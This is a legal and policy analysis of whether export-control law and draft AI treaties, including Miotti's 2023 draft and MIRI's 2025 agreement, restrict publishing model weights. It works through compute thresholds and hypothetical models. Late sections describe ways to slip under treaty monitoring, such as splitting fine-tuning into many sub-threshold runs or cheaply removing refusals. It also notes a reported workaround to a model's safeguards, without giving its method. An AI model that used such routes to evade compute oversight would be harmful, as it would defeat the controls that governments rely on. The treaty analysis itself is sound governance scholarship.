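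NTIA had reached a similar conclusion six months earlier. Its report, as quoted in the R Street Institute's *Regulators are misguided in efforts to restrict open-source AI*, found too little evidence of marginal risk either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. NTIA wanted the government to collect evidence on risks and compare it with set thresholds before changing policy. The exemption was also easier for BIS to grant because, according to King & Spalding, no known open-weight model in January 2025 had been trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it released no known model from the controls at the time.

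Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, gives the more practical reason that nobody can contain a model's worldwide distribution after its release. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Reddie's reason explains only why a government would not bother to control copies of a released model. The government could still require a licence before the first release, as Commerce does for gun files.

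*The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the exemption left most open-source development outside the controls. The policy makes more sense if BIS aimed to stop rivals from getting capabilities they couldn't get otherwise, since controlling a secret model weaker than a public one wouldn't serve that aim. The same exemption would work against a treaty that tries to keep anyone from having models above a certain size.

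The rule never came into full operation. On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, the Trump administration's BIS announced it was rescinding the framework, which it said had "stifled American innovation". BIS objected to the burden on companies and the treatment of friendly countries, not to the exemption for published weights. Reddie describes 4E091 as unenforced, while the Harvard Law Review describes it as rescinded. As of August 2026, section 734.7 still had exceptions only for encryption software and gun files.

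### The June 2026 directive on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Thirteen months later, Commerce imposed a much stricter control on models that nobody could download. On 12 June 2026 it informed Anthropic that the company needed a licence to export Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Fable is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use, and that the government acted after Amazon found what officials considered a way around them. Anthropic replied that the workarounds were simple and that other public models had similar ones. Khawam writes that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos without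 a licence, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls altogether. In a letter quoted in Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’*, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. During those 18 days Anthropic needed a licence to let a foreigner use Fable, although foreigners could still download open models without one.

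Harvard Law Review doubts that Commerce had the power to do this. The EAR treat the release of technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country, but BIS has usually taken "release" to mean handing over something that reveals the technology, such as source code. Fable's users never see its weights. Commerce might answer that users can extract a model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. But under the EAR, giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program is not an export, even if he could laboriously reconstruct its source code. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June.

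| Item | Public posting | A copy or access for one chosen foreigner |
|---|---|---|
| Most unclassified technology and software under the EAR | No licence | Licence if the item, user and destination require one |
| Ready-to-use gun files, since May 2021 | Under the EAR, so a licence may be needed | Same |
| Weights above 10^26 operations, under the 2025 rule | No licence | Licence, unless an exception applied |
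| Hosted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 to 26 June 2026 | Anthropic did not publish the weights | Licence, even to send a question |

### Whether a treaty silent on publication would import the exclusion

Suppose an AI treaty bans the transfer of models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP "to any recipient whatsoever" and doesn't mention publication. A government laboratory posts test model D online. Its government then argues that export controls have exempted published material for decades, and that the treaty's drafters must have assumed the same exemption.

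The government can find support in Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, which gives a term a special meaning if the parties intended one and requires interpreters to consider other relevant rules of international law that apply between the parties. The negotiators of an AI treaty would probably include officials who run export licensing, and "transfer" is a standard term in that field. The first part of the NSG's guidelines is called "Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers", and the same guidelines exempt public-domain technology.

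The government can also point out that Commerce had to add a paragraph to its rules to control published gun files, because its general rule would have exempted them. The 2025 framework, the most ambitious American attempt to control weights, also exempted published ones. On this view, treaty drafters who wanted to end such a familiar exemption would have said so.

Free speech law gives some support to a narrow reading of the ban. The United States would struggle to get a prior restraint against a publisher, so it would be surprising if it had promised one without anybody mentioning it. The burden on open developers would also be large. An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are and so destroy the core of open access. Perhaps a state's silence should not be read as accepting that burden. However, the International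 Court of Justice held in 2009 that interpreters should not read a treaty narrowly just because it limits a state's sovereignty.

The complaining state can answer that governments write down the exclusion for published information when they want it. The EAR, the Wassenaar notes, the NSG guidelines and the EU regulation all contain it, but the transfer clauses of the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention do not. Governments would not have needed to write it down if everyone understood it to apply anyway.

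Export law also has no single exclusion for published material that could be read into a treaty. Commerce's version protects a first release, but the Dutch government's reading of the EU version does not. The State Department denied that Wilson could exempt his own gun files by posting them. Wassenaar and the NSG are political arrangements that do not bind their members, so a court might well not count their notes as rules of international law. China belongs to the NSG but not to Wassenaar, which weakens any claim that both sides of a treaty between China and the United States shared the same background. Commerce's rules also do not show that Washington regards the exemption for weights as permanent. BIS justified it by the balance of benefits and risks at the time, and Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reports that some administration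 officials suggested they were about to restrict Chinese open models.

Under the Vienna Convention, later practice means practice in applying the treaty itself. The Commerce Department's 2025 actions under the EAR are therefore at most background, since they cannot show how states understood an AI treaty that didn't exist yet.

The clause's purpose is the strongest argument against the exclusion. Export licensing depends on who receives an item, so officials can't do much with a file that is going to everyone. The treaty bans transfer "to any recipient whatsoever", so the recipient's identity doesn't matter. If the exclusion applied, the laboratory would breach the treaty by emailing D to one university but not by publishing it for every university, army and criminal group with a server. Importing the rest of the 2025 rule would be even worse, because each published model would exempt every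 smaller closed model from the treaty's limit.

The complaining state has the better case when weights are released for the first time. The publisher's government has a stronger defense if the weights were already public, because every version of the exclusion covers such weights in some form and another copy adds little to what anyone can get. A state laboratory that reposted DeepSeek-V3 might succeed with that defense, though not certainly, because "any recipient whatsoever" has no exception for recipients who could have found the file elsewhere.

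A treaty could settle the question by defining "transfer" to include making weights publicly available by any means, with a separate rule for weights published before a fixed date. If the parties wanted to protect open release, they could instead copy the wording of section 734.7.

Each state would also have to change its own export law to match. If the United States joined a treaty that banned public release and enforced it through the EAR without amending section 734.7, the exclusion would still apply domestically. A company could then post D, and BIS could not use the EAR to stop it. Other parties could hold the United States responsible if the treaty required it to prevent such releases.

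## The 2023 draft Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous AI

Miotti's draft treaty bans the transfer of large AI models without mentioning publication, so a publisher's government could argue that published weights fall outside the ban. But the draft also bans possessing those models. Export law doesn't regulate what people keep on their own computers at home, so borrowing its exclusion for published material would not excuse the people who download a model or the developer who already had it.

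### Purpose and sources

Miotti wrote the text with Akash Wasil. Its main provision caps the computation anyone may use to develop an AI system. The preamble puts the risks of AI on a par with those of nuclear war and uncontrolled pandemics, and states that nobody should build human-level AI until the international community is confident it can control it. Unlike the NPT, the draft gives no group of states a right to keep what the others must give up.

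The draft's reference list includes the NPT, the Chemical Weapons Convention and an earlier draft treaty, the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC). Miotti and Wasil used the NPT's language mostly in the later articles. The commitment to negotiate in good faith to end an AI arms race resembles NPT Article VI, and a party may withdraw if "extraordinary events" threaten its "supreme interests", as in NPT Article X. They did not copy "to any recipient whatsoever" or "directly, or indirectly". The draft's list of banned acts is closer to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which forbids every party to develop, acquire, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons.

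*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes the 2023 draft by Tolga Bilge. Under the draft, only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could develop models above 10^23 FLOP, nobody could develop any above 2.5×10^25 FLOP, and an international commission would oversee the treaty. The review mentions no provision on publishing models. Under these thresholds, anyone could train test models A and B, but only the joint laboratory could train C and D. Public access to new models of that size would then depend mostly on whether the laboratory chose to publish them.

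*Urging an International AI Treaty*, an open letter, calls for a joint laboratory, a commission, and public access to safe models through APIs (connections to models on their developers' servers). It does not mention weights. By contrast, the Centre for Future Generations specifically addressed open-sourcing models trained with 10^25 FLOP or more in its recommendations for the AI summit in South Korea, which suggests that a drafter who wants a rule on publication can write one in a line.

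### Where the two thresholds fall

The Danger Threshold of 10^21 FLOP is very low. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts the training of GPT-2, which OpenAI published in 2019, at 2×10^21 FLOP, and that of GPT-4 at 2×10^25. GPT-2 therefore used twice the compute at which regulation begins, and GPT-4 used twenty times the compute at which the ban begins. Scholefield and colleagues list 10^21 as the lowest threshold among the proposals they compare. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold for models with systemic risk at 10^25.

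*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares eight proposals, lists one by Miotti with much higher thresholds: a ban above 10^27 FLOP and regulation above 10^25. All four test models would be below both, so whether posting D breaks the rules depends on which of Miotti's thresholds a treaty adopts.

The 2023 draft also defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, which use fairly high-precision numbers. Developers now do much of their training at lower precision to save time, and DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers. On a literal reading, most of that work wouldn't count, and V3 would fall far below the ban's threshold. A court would probably look for a way to convert lower-precision operations to 32-bit equivalents, because the literal reading would defeat the treaty, but the draft doesn't provide one.

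### Article II and the four test models

Article II bans the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of models above the Moratorium Threshold of 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, states have to regulate only development and use. The draft sets no size-based requirements for models below 10^21 FLOP, though states may regulate them.

| Test model | Training it | Posting the weights | Keeping a downloaded copy | Running it |
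|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No duty | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| B | Regulated | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Regulated |
| C | Regulated | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Regulated |
| D | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A separate paragraph bans developing or using human-level AI of any size, so a small model could still be illegal because of what it can do.

Article II controls "systems", so one could argue that it does not cover a file of weights. That is difficult to argue because the draft's definition of artificial intelligence includes a system developed in software. If the argument succeeded, neither the ban on possession nor the ban on transfer would cover weights.

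Suppose a company in a party state trains D after the treaty takes effect and posts it on a hosting platform. The company has broken the ban on development by training D, and the ban on possession by keeping it. Posting the file is a transfer, and arguably also a deployment. The platform and each person who downloads D then possess it. Anyone who runs it also breaks the ban on use, and anyone who reposts the file makes a new transfer.

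These are violations of national law by companies and individuals. Article V requires the state to take appropriate measures to enforce the treaty, so one illegal upload would not by itself put the state in breach.

A government laboratory that posted D would raise a different problem, because Article II requires states to prohibit these acts but does not expressly forbid states to commit them. The International Court of Justice addressed a similar gap in its 2007 genocide judgment, reasoning that a state's duty to prevent genocide implies a duty not to commit it. By the same logic, the state would be in breach as soon as someone received a copy of D from the laboratory.

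### Whether the ban on possession makes "transfer" redundant

Anyone who posts D must first have a copy, so a state that enforced the ban on possession could nearly always punish the publisher without relying on the ban on transfer. The transfer clause matters more in the NPT, because the nuclear powers may lawfully keep their weapons.

The ban on transfer still covers some people whom the ban on possession does not. A broker might sell a password to someone else's server, or run an index that helps people find D through BitTorrent, without having the file. Some organisations might also hold such models legally. The draft contains no exemption yet, but Article VI envisages an international agency that would research highly powerful AI, and the agency would probably need copies. If the agency held D legally, a researcher there who posted it would still breach the ban on transfer.

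Publishing a model is also worse than keeping it. Someone who secretly keeps D can still delete it, but a publisher can't delete the copies that strangers have downloaded. A separate transfer offence lets courts punish the publisher more severely. Courts also try to give every word in a treaty some effect, and they would have little reason to treat "transfer" as redundant. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the same overlap, since it bans both keeping and transferring chemical weapons.

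The ban on possession covers releases that a ban on transfer cannot. The draft would take effect 60 days after only two states ratified it, so most AI laboratories could be in countries outside the treaty. If one of those laboratories posted D, no party would have transferred anything, but every party would still have to prohibit its residents from keeping a copy.

It would also immediately make many people offenders. If the treaty took effect now with its original thresholds, everyone in a party state with a copy of DeepSeek-V3, which is about D's size, would possess a prohibited system, even if they got it innocently. The Chemical Weapons Convention gave governments ten years to destroy their stocks, but this draft sets no period for deleting files.

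Enforcement would be difficult, too. Article V requires states to report "large concentrations" of advanced chips, without defining the term, and inspectors could use those reports to look for prohibited training. But the reports wouldn't reveal a copy of D on a disk in someone's office. Even a running copy might need only one rented server, which is unlikely to count as a large concentration. Police would seldom know where to look for the file, though they could easily prove possession if they found it.

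### Who must show that a released model is safe

Article II does not mention transfer or possession for B and C. Both words appear in the paragraph just above, so an interpreter would probably conclude that the drafters left them out on purpose and that the treaty allows open release. Article VII, which commits states to work towards sharing the benefits of safe AI globally, supports this reading.

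The requirement is difficult to meet after the release, because any entity "developing or using" a model between the thresholds must show that it follows appropriate regulations and safeguards. Suppose a company has an outside auditor examine C and posts the weights, and a hospital downloads them to summarise patient records. The company has shown what it did during development, but the hospital must also show compliance because it is using C. It can describe its data security and what it uses C for, but it knows little about how the company trained the model. A student running C at a university has the same duty and can show even less.

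A state could let the developer's evidence cover every user, but then the words "or using" would add very little. It could also require each user to register. That would work for a hosted model, because its owner can refuse unregistered users, but not for published weights, because nobody checks who downloads a public file.

Who bears the burden of proof matters a great deal. Scholefield and colleagues report that Miotti and Wasil, in another paper, want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety", ideally by showing that they understand how a system reaches its conclusions. Miotti and Wasil concede that nobody can do this yet and would accept broader risk assessments. Luca Righetti, whom the review also discusses, assumes instead that policymakers will have to prove a model dangerous. A student who runs C without filing anything breaks the rules if users bear the burden, but if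 the state bears it, the student may run C until an official produces evidence of danger.

Article II includes information security among its examples of safeguards. According to the same review, treaty proposals include it partly because thieves who obtain a model's weights can remove its safety filters. One government could reasonably decide that a developer who publishes the weights has failed to secure them, and so forbid open releases of B and C. Another could follow the 2025 American rule, whose security guidelines exempted intentional publication. Both would comply with the treaty, and people in the first country could download the weights from the second.

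C could also become a prohibited model after its release. Turning DeepSeek-V3 into R1 took 6.1×10^23 FLOP of extra training, by Epoch AI's estimate. If someone downloaded C and gave it the same amount of extra training, the total would be 1.11×10^24 FLOP, just above the Moratorium Threshold. The draft measures the computation required to develop a system, which seems to include both the original and the extra training. The company that posted C would have transferred only a permitted model, but the release would have saved the other developer the first 5×10^23 FLOP of training.

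### Withdrawing access to a downloaded model

Article IV requires states to prepare and regularly test emergency plans. States must be able to stop a dangerous training run or the proliferation of a dangerous model, and the example given for proliferation is withdrawing API access. That works for a hosted model, but a downloaded copy runs without contacting the developer, so there is no access to withdraw. Orders to hosting platforms and cloud companies wouldn't reach copies on private machines or on servers in other countries.

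A complaining state might cite Article IV against open release even where Article II allows it. The article requires each party to demonstrate that it has "the capacity to respond effectively", and a party that lets a company publish C gives up much of its capacity to stop C from spreading. The publisher's government would answer that Article IV concerns only dangerous models, which the draft defines as those that have human-level abilities or pose severe security risks. If C meets neither condition when the company posts it, no emergency plan has to cover it.

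That is a good answer on the day of release. It is weaker if someone later finds a way to make C dangerous, because the government will then need a plan and be unable to carry one out. Before allowing the release, a cautious government would therefore judge whether it could manage without a recall.

### When a lowered threshold overtakes a lawful release

Article III requires the parties to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the Moratorium Threshold. Miotti and Wasil expected that, as methods improved, developers would need less computation to build a dangerous system, so a fixed threshold would let more dangerous models through. Scholefield and colleagues note that Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study compute thresholds, would revise them as often as every couple of months.

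If the parties halved the threshold at each yearly review, it would be 5×10^23 FLOP after the first review, exactly C's size, and 2.5×10^23 after the second. A company that had lawfully posted C in the first year would then have a prohibited system on its website. At this rate B would become illegal at the eighth review and A at the eleventh.

The original posting would remain lawful, but the company would have to take the page down because each new download would transfer a prohibited system. Everyone in a party state who had a copy would also have to delete it, including people who had never heard of the review. The ban on possession makes this problem far worse than a ban on transfer alone would, because possession continues for as long as the file exists.

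The draft has no exception for models released before a threshold changed, though there is a good argument for one. New training methods let developers get more ability out of each operation, but they don't improve models already trained, so C is no more dangerous merely because a later model of the same size would be. The parties could apply each lower threshold only to models trained after the review.

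However, one of the draft's examples of progress is the discovery of new prompting techniques (better ways of wording a request to a model), which also work on old models. Anyone who has C's weights can use a new technique on it or fine-tune it with a newer method. An exception for old releases would therefore leave some increasingly capable models in circulation. The exception may still be worthwhile, because the alternative is to search private computers for files that people obtained legally.

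It is also unclear whether a review could bind a state that objected. The draft sets no voting rule, and it gives the power to adjust both thresholds to an agency that the parties have yet to create. If lowering a threshold counts as amending the treaty, the Vienna Convention's default rule would bind only the parties that accepted the change. C could then be legal in one party state and illegal in another.

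Developers would have to plan for this before publishing a model. If the threshold halved every year, a company that wanted an open model to stay legal for five years would have to train it with no more than about 3×10^22 FLOP. B would meet that limit, but C would not, even though the treaty would permit C's release on the day the company posted it.

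## The 2025 MIRI draft agreement

MIRI's Technical Governance Team released *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025, and a conference published it in July 2026. None of its fifteen articles regulates the release of a model's weights. The draft limits training instead, so that the most dangerous models never exist to be published. People in a party state could keep, run and share copies of DeepSeek-V3, which Miotti's draft would require them to delete.

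### An opening article modelled on the NPT, without a transfer clause

The agreement would begin with a coalition led by the United States and China. The two countries would form an Executive Council, in which each has a veto, and would oversee a Coalition Technical Body (CTB) that coordinates monitoring and adjusts the technical rules.

Article I bans the development and deployment of artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. It also forbids each party to permit activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence. MIRI doesn't believe that current models can do this, so publishing one would not count as deploying superintelligence.

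The notes quote Article I of the NPT as precedent, but explain that the draft goes further because it is meant to stop a weapon from ever existing, whereas the NPT is meant to contain one that already exists. MIRI considers a single superintelligence, built by anyone, as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange, so it isn't enough for states to refrain from helping others build one. The notes also quote a protocol on blinding laser weapons, which forbids its parties to transfer such weapons to "any State or non-State entity". MIRI did not copy either treaty's ban on transfer into the draft's Article I.

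The NPT's words "to any recipient whatsoever" appear again in the notes to Article VI, as precedent for controls on chips. Under that article, no party may sell or transfer AI chips, or the equipment for making them, unless the CTB authorises and tracks the sale. The CTB would normally approve chip sales between parties. Sales of manufacturing equipment would need the consent of the whole Executive Council. The CTB would normally refuse exports of either to countries outside the agreement.

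According to the notes, parties could go further and stop outsiders from renting chips or using hosted models. The notes contain no proposal to stop outsiders from downloading models, but a ban on hosted access would achieve little if comparable weights were on a public website.

### Three limits on training

The first limit, the Monitored Threshold, is 10^22 FLOP. A developer planning a larger training run must report it to the CTB in advance, with the training code, the data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors must visit the site, and both must approve the run in writing. The developer may use only techniques on the CTB's whitelist. The CTB can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities and can ask for copies of the model, including the finished version.

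The draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP, which it calls the Strict Threshold. The CTB may make exceptions for activities it considers safe, such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

The third limit is 10^23 FLOP for post-training, and the draft counts any further training of a model created before the agreement as post-training. Someone who downloads an old model and trains it further therefore has a tenth of the allowance of someone who trains a new model from scratch. The Monitored Threshold also applies, so a fine-tuning run above 10^22 FLOP needs the same approval as any other run of that size.

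The draft also closes a loophole in Miotti's definition of FLOP, which might not count most of DeepSeek-V3's low-precision training. The MIRI draft counts the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the number of operations in the format the developer used, whichever is higher, so DeepSeek's 8-bit operations would count in full.

The limits are deliberately low. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a training run at the Strict Threshold would cost about a million dollars. It also estimates that two models with public weights exceed the threshold, DeepSeek-R1 at about 4×10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at about 5×10^24. According to the notes to the draft, developers had trained an estimated 50 to 100 models above it by mid-2025.

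### Weights that are already public

In the notes to Article IV, MIRI concedes that many of those 50 to 100 models will have public weights by the time an agreement takes effect, and that "it is not feasible to prevent people from using them". MIRI thinks it is feasible to prevent large modifications, which is the purpose of the limit on post-training. It says explicitly that people may keep using models created before the agreement, whatever their size, and may post-train them up to the limit.

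The distinction between using a model and training one follows from the hardware each needs. Article V requires owners to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a facility that inspectors can monitor. In 2025 a set of 16 cost about $500,000, so few individuals own that many. An H200 chip is about as fast as an H100 but has more memory, so a server with eight H200s can run DeepSeek-V3 with only about half the computing power that triggers monitoring. Its owner could run V3 for years without declaring anything, but training V3 from scratch on it would take more than a decade.

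Anyone may therefore lawfully repost an old model. If a mirror site hosts V3's weights after the agreement takes effect, neither the site nor the state where it operates is in breach. The draft has no transfer clause for models, so the question in the previous sections of whether each download of an old file left online is a new transfer does not arise.

### The four test models, before and after

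In the first case, developers finished test models A to D before the agreement took effect. All four may stay in use, and their owners may post the weights or leave them up. Even D, which was trained with 3×10^24 FLOP, three times the Strict Threshold, is legal, because the limits apply to training runs and D's is over.

Now suppose that developers start training all four after the agreement takes effect.

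| Test model | Made before the agreement | Made after the agreement | Rule on posting the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | May stay in use | Training needs no approval | None |
| B | May stay in use | Training needs no approval | None |
| C | May stay in use | Both inspectors must approve training | None |
| D | May stay in use | Training banned, unless the CTB grants an exception | None |

A and B are below the Monitored Threshold, so developers can train and publish them without telling anyone. C's developer needs approval for the training run, but not for the release. The inspectors may withhold approval or require modifications, and an American or Chinese inspector might agree to the run only if the developer promised to keep the weights private. The article doesn't mention such a condition, and the developer could object that inspectors are there to check the training.

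Nobody may train D. If a company does so secretly and posts the weights, the complaint is about the training. The draft presumes that unauthorised training above the limits is aimed at creating superintelligence, so the run falls under Article I as well as Article IV. But that presumption concerns the developer's aim, not whether D is a superintelligence, so posting D is not obviously a second breach.

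The draft also has no rule for finished weights. A party that discovers an illegal training run must report it and halt it if it is still going, but no article requires anyone to delete the weights. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it may impose further restrictions on a party's AI activities, and it could presumably use that power to have the weights taken down in that country.

For new models, the ban on training achieves most of what a transfer clause would, because a model such as D can't be published if nobody trains it. A state that stops an illegal run before it finishes also prevents the release, and a run that occupies hundreds of chips for weeks is easier to catch than an upload that takes an afternoon.

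A training ban does not protect a party from releases elsewhere. If a laboratory in a country outside the agreement trains D and posts it, the parties may impose sanctions on that country or, as a last resort, attack the laboratory's computers. But their own residents may download and run D. Miotti's ban on possession would cover those residents.

### Publication in Articles VIII to XV

Article VIII is the only article that bans publishing anything. It restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify, such as much better training methods, ways to spread training over many unmonitored sites, and more efficient AI chips. The CTB sorts this research into a controlled category, which it monitors, and a banned one. Parties may not help, encourage or share banned research, including by publishing it.

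Publishing weights doesn't ordinarily publish the method that produced them, though a technical report on the same model might well do so. A copy of NPT Article I would have the opposite effect between two recognised AI powers, since it would ban them from transferring the model to each other but allow them to share the method.

Article VIII of an earlier version, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was broader. It covered any improvement in the efficiency of AI "development, deployment, or use", which would include better ways of compressing a model to run on cheap hardware. People who adapt open models often do this kind of work. The November 2025 text drops that wording and covers only training methods that would greatly increase the abilities of general-purpose systems or greatly reduce the computation needed to develop them.

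Articles IX to XII deal with enforcement, but none of them is aimed at the release of weights. Article IX lets the CTB arrange interviews with researchers and place auditors in organisations that might be doing banned work. Article X protects whistleblowers. The notes list violations they might report, including illegal training, hidden chips and banned research, but the list doesn't include publishing weights. Article XI sets up a procedure for disputes. Article XII permits sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military force against anyone working towards superintelligence.

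Article XIII lets the CTB test only models that came out of declared training. If developers made A and B after the agreement, the CTB couldn't test them under the article, because nobody has to declare runs that small. The same is true of models from before the agreement, unless someone put them through a declared post-training run. The CTB uses the results to decide whether to change the general limits. It doesn't certify models as safe to publish, and the article doesn't provide for retesting a model after people have downloaded and altered it. The CTB could download a public model and test it, but it would have no power to act on that copy if the results were bad.

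Article XIV allows the Executive Council to amend the agreement by consensus, so the United States and China could add a rule on publication without a vote of the other parties. Article XV requires a state that withdraws to prove, during a year's notice, that it will be unable to develop, train or deploy systems above the thresholds. The draft has no other rule on deploying models of a given size. A withdrawing state must give up or disable its large chip clusters, but it could keep any weights it had downloaded, along with servers small enough to escape monitoring.

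A complaining state could still invoke Article I, which bars a party from permitting activities that materially advance towards superintelligence. Giving a very capable model to every laboratory in the world might do that. But the article adds the words "as described in this Agreement", and Articles IV to IX describe training, chips and research. The complaint would probably fail unless the CTB, which may elaborate the list of dangerous activities, had added publication to it, a change the United States or China could veto.

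### A closed model published after the agreement

Suppose a company finishes training a model with 5×10^25 FLOP, fifty times the Strict Threshold, a month before the agreement takes effect. It sells access but keeps the weights secret, then a year later posts them for anyone to download. Since the agreement took effect, it has not trained anything, moved any chips or built a superintelligence, so it has broken none of the draft's main rules. A government laboratory could do the same. Claude Mythos 5, which the United States briefly placed under export control in June 2026, would be in this position if Anthropic still had the weights when an agreement took effect.

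Such a release would matter more under the agreement than it does today, when a leading model is surpassed within months and publishing an old one adds little. MIRI wants the halt to be able to last decades if necessary. During that time nobody could lawfully train a general-purpose model of the same size, so the company's model might remain among the best. Publishing it would give every country, including those that had refused to join, a model that the agreement forbids them to make.

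The NPT needs its transfer clause for much the same reason, since it lets the nuclear powers keep weapons that the other parties may not build. MIRI's draft would similarly let companies keep large models from before the agreement, but would not forbid them to transfer those models. Miotti's draft avoids the problem by banning possession as well.

The best argument against the company comes from Article VIII. Nobody can run a model's weights without knowing its architecture, so a company that publishes a usable model has to reveal the architecture too. The draft lists architectures among the methods used to create frontier models. If the architecture included an important improvement that the company had kept secret, the CTB could classify that improvement as banned research, and the parties could not share it. The article has no exception for work done before the agreement. However, MIRI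 intends developers to keep using methods that existed beforehand, and a company whose architecture was already well known would reveal nothing new.

It is hard to predict how often companies would publish in this way. The ban on training makes a large closed model more valuable because competitors can't train a replacement, which gives its owner a strong reason to keep it private. A company that was going bankrupt or had lost out to a better closed model might publish anyway, as might a government that wanted goodwill in countries without their own AI industries.

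The deadline would add a further incentive, because developers would know for months that an agreement was coming, and anyone with a large model nearly finished would hurry to complete it. The owner of a model that was only half-trained at the deadline might claim that it already existed, but all the remaining training would then count as post-training, and the 10^23 limit would leave little room to finish it.

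Theft would have the same result as deliberate publication. No article requires companies to guard the weights of old models, although an appendix on immediate steps recommends better security for AI projects. The parties would have to register their large chip clusters with the CTB every 90 days, but the draft has no register of closed models, so the CTB might not know which models could be stolen.

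A narrow transfer clause could close the gap by banning anyone from making available the weights of any model above the Strict Threshold, unless they were already public when the agreement took effect. Mirror sites for V3 would remain legal, and the clause would apply to a limited number of owners whom the authorities could identify in advance. Other countries would probably resent it for the same reason many resent the NPT. It would let American and Chinese companies keep a permanent advantage while everyone else was under a training ban.

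### Why MIRI controls training

MIRI would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a new model's abilities before training it. MIRI argues that by the time testers find a dangerous ability, it may be impossible to contain the model. Developers can estimate how much computation a training run will use before they start, and inspectors can check it by monitoring chips. Computation is only a rough guide to ability, since better data or methods can make a smaller model outperform a larger one.

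Monitoring use would also be more intrusive than monitoring training. Training needs very fast connections between chips and usually happens in large data centres, while people can run models almost anywhere. Inspectors could slow the connections in a data centre so that its chips can answer users' questions but can't train a new model. To check that nobody asks an existing model to do something dangerous, inspectors would have to look at what users do, and MIRI isn't sure that anyone could do this reliably.

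A ban on using popular open models would also make it much harder to persuade countries to join, and would mostly affect people with no connection to superintelligence research. The draft lets members keep their chips, data centres and today's AI services, which gives countries something to lose by staying out.

These reasons all depend on stopping before dangerous models exist. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that if a model could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would have to control its use as well as its training. MIRI judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously that dangerous, but it imagined the agreement starting a year or two after the draft's release. By then, closed models would be more capable than the ones MIRI judged.

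MIRI also thought it plausible that AI systems could carry out frontier AI research on their own within a couple of years. It warns that the research restrictions would become harder to verify if that ability spread widely. Publishing such a system's weights is the quickest way to spread the ability, so a single release could weaken the agreement without breaching it.

Other dangers of open release are mostly outside the agreement's purpose. MIRI notes that AI companies can no longer rule out that their models would substantially help novices make biological or chemical weapons. A model far from superintelligence could give such help. The draft's only measure for this problem is an early step in an appendix, in which the United States would work with China on standards for open-weight models and for testing them.

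### Small runs and cheaper methods

One objection is that a determined user doesn't need a large training run. Removing a model's refusals, for example, takes far less than 10^22 FLOP, so nobody would have to report it. Post-training can also add abilities, and MIRI acknowledges that researchers understand its effect on performance much less well than that of initial training.

The limit on post-training is also hard to enforce on small clusters. By MIRI's estimate, 16 H100 chips running at half their capacity would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. At that rate, a group with a cluster just small enough to avoid monitoring could pass the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP after 73 days. A model as large as V3 would strain the cluster's memory, but the group could choose a smaller one or train only part of it.

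Open weights also make it easier to divide training into smaller runs. The draft limits each run, whereas Miotti's draft appears to count all the computation that went into a system. Turning V3 into R1 took about 6.1×10^23 FLOP, far over MIRI's limit for a single run. If the work were split into 68 runs of 9×10^21 FLOP, no run would reach the Monitored Threshold. Volunteers could each do one run and post the result for the next person to continue. Using one small cluster at a time, this would take about fifteen months. Article VIII restricts methods designed to evade the limits, which would cover an organised scheme, but it would be difficult to apply to strangers who merely improve one another's models.

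Training methods are also becoming more efficient. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, and thinks the recent trend is faster. Even at a factor of three, training that needs 10^24 FLOP now would need only 10^22 after a little more than four years. A developer could then do without any oversight what the agreement originally banned. A single discovery could speed this up. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven.

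MIRI replies that it set the limits well below the largest existing models to leave a margin. The CTB can propose lower limits, and in an emergency its director can impose them for thirty days without the Executive Council's agreement. Tests of newly trained models would show whether developers were building more capable models with the same amount of computation. The whitelist would keep new methods out of monitored runs, and the research restrictions are meant to stop people from inventing them. MIRI calls the result a gamble because nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would take.

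The reply is fairly convincing about superintelligence. If research really stopped, a week of fine-tuning an old model would be unlikely to produce superintelligence. The reply is much less convincing about what people could do with published weights. If the CTB lowered the Monitored Threshold to 10^21 FLOP, the same 16 chips could pass it in less than a day, so hobbyists would start breaking the rule and inspectors would have almost no chance of noticing. The whitelist doesn't apply to runs below the Monitored Threshold. That leaves the research restrictions, which can keep new methods from spreading but have no effect on what people already know from published work.

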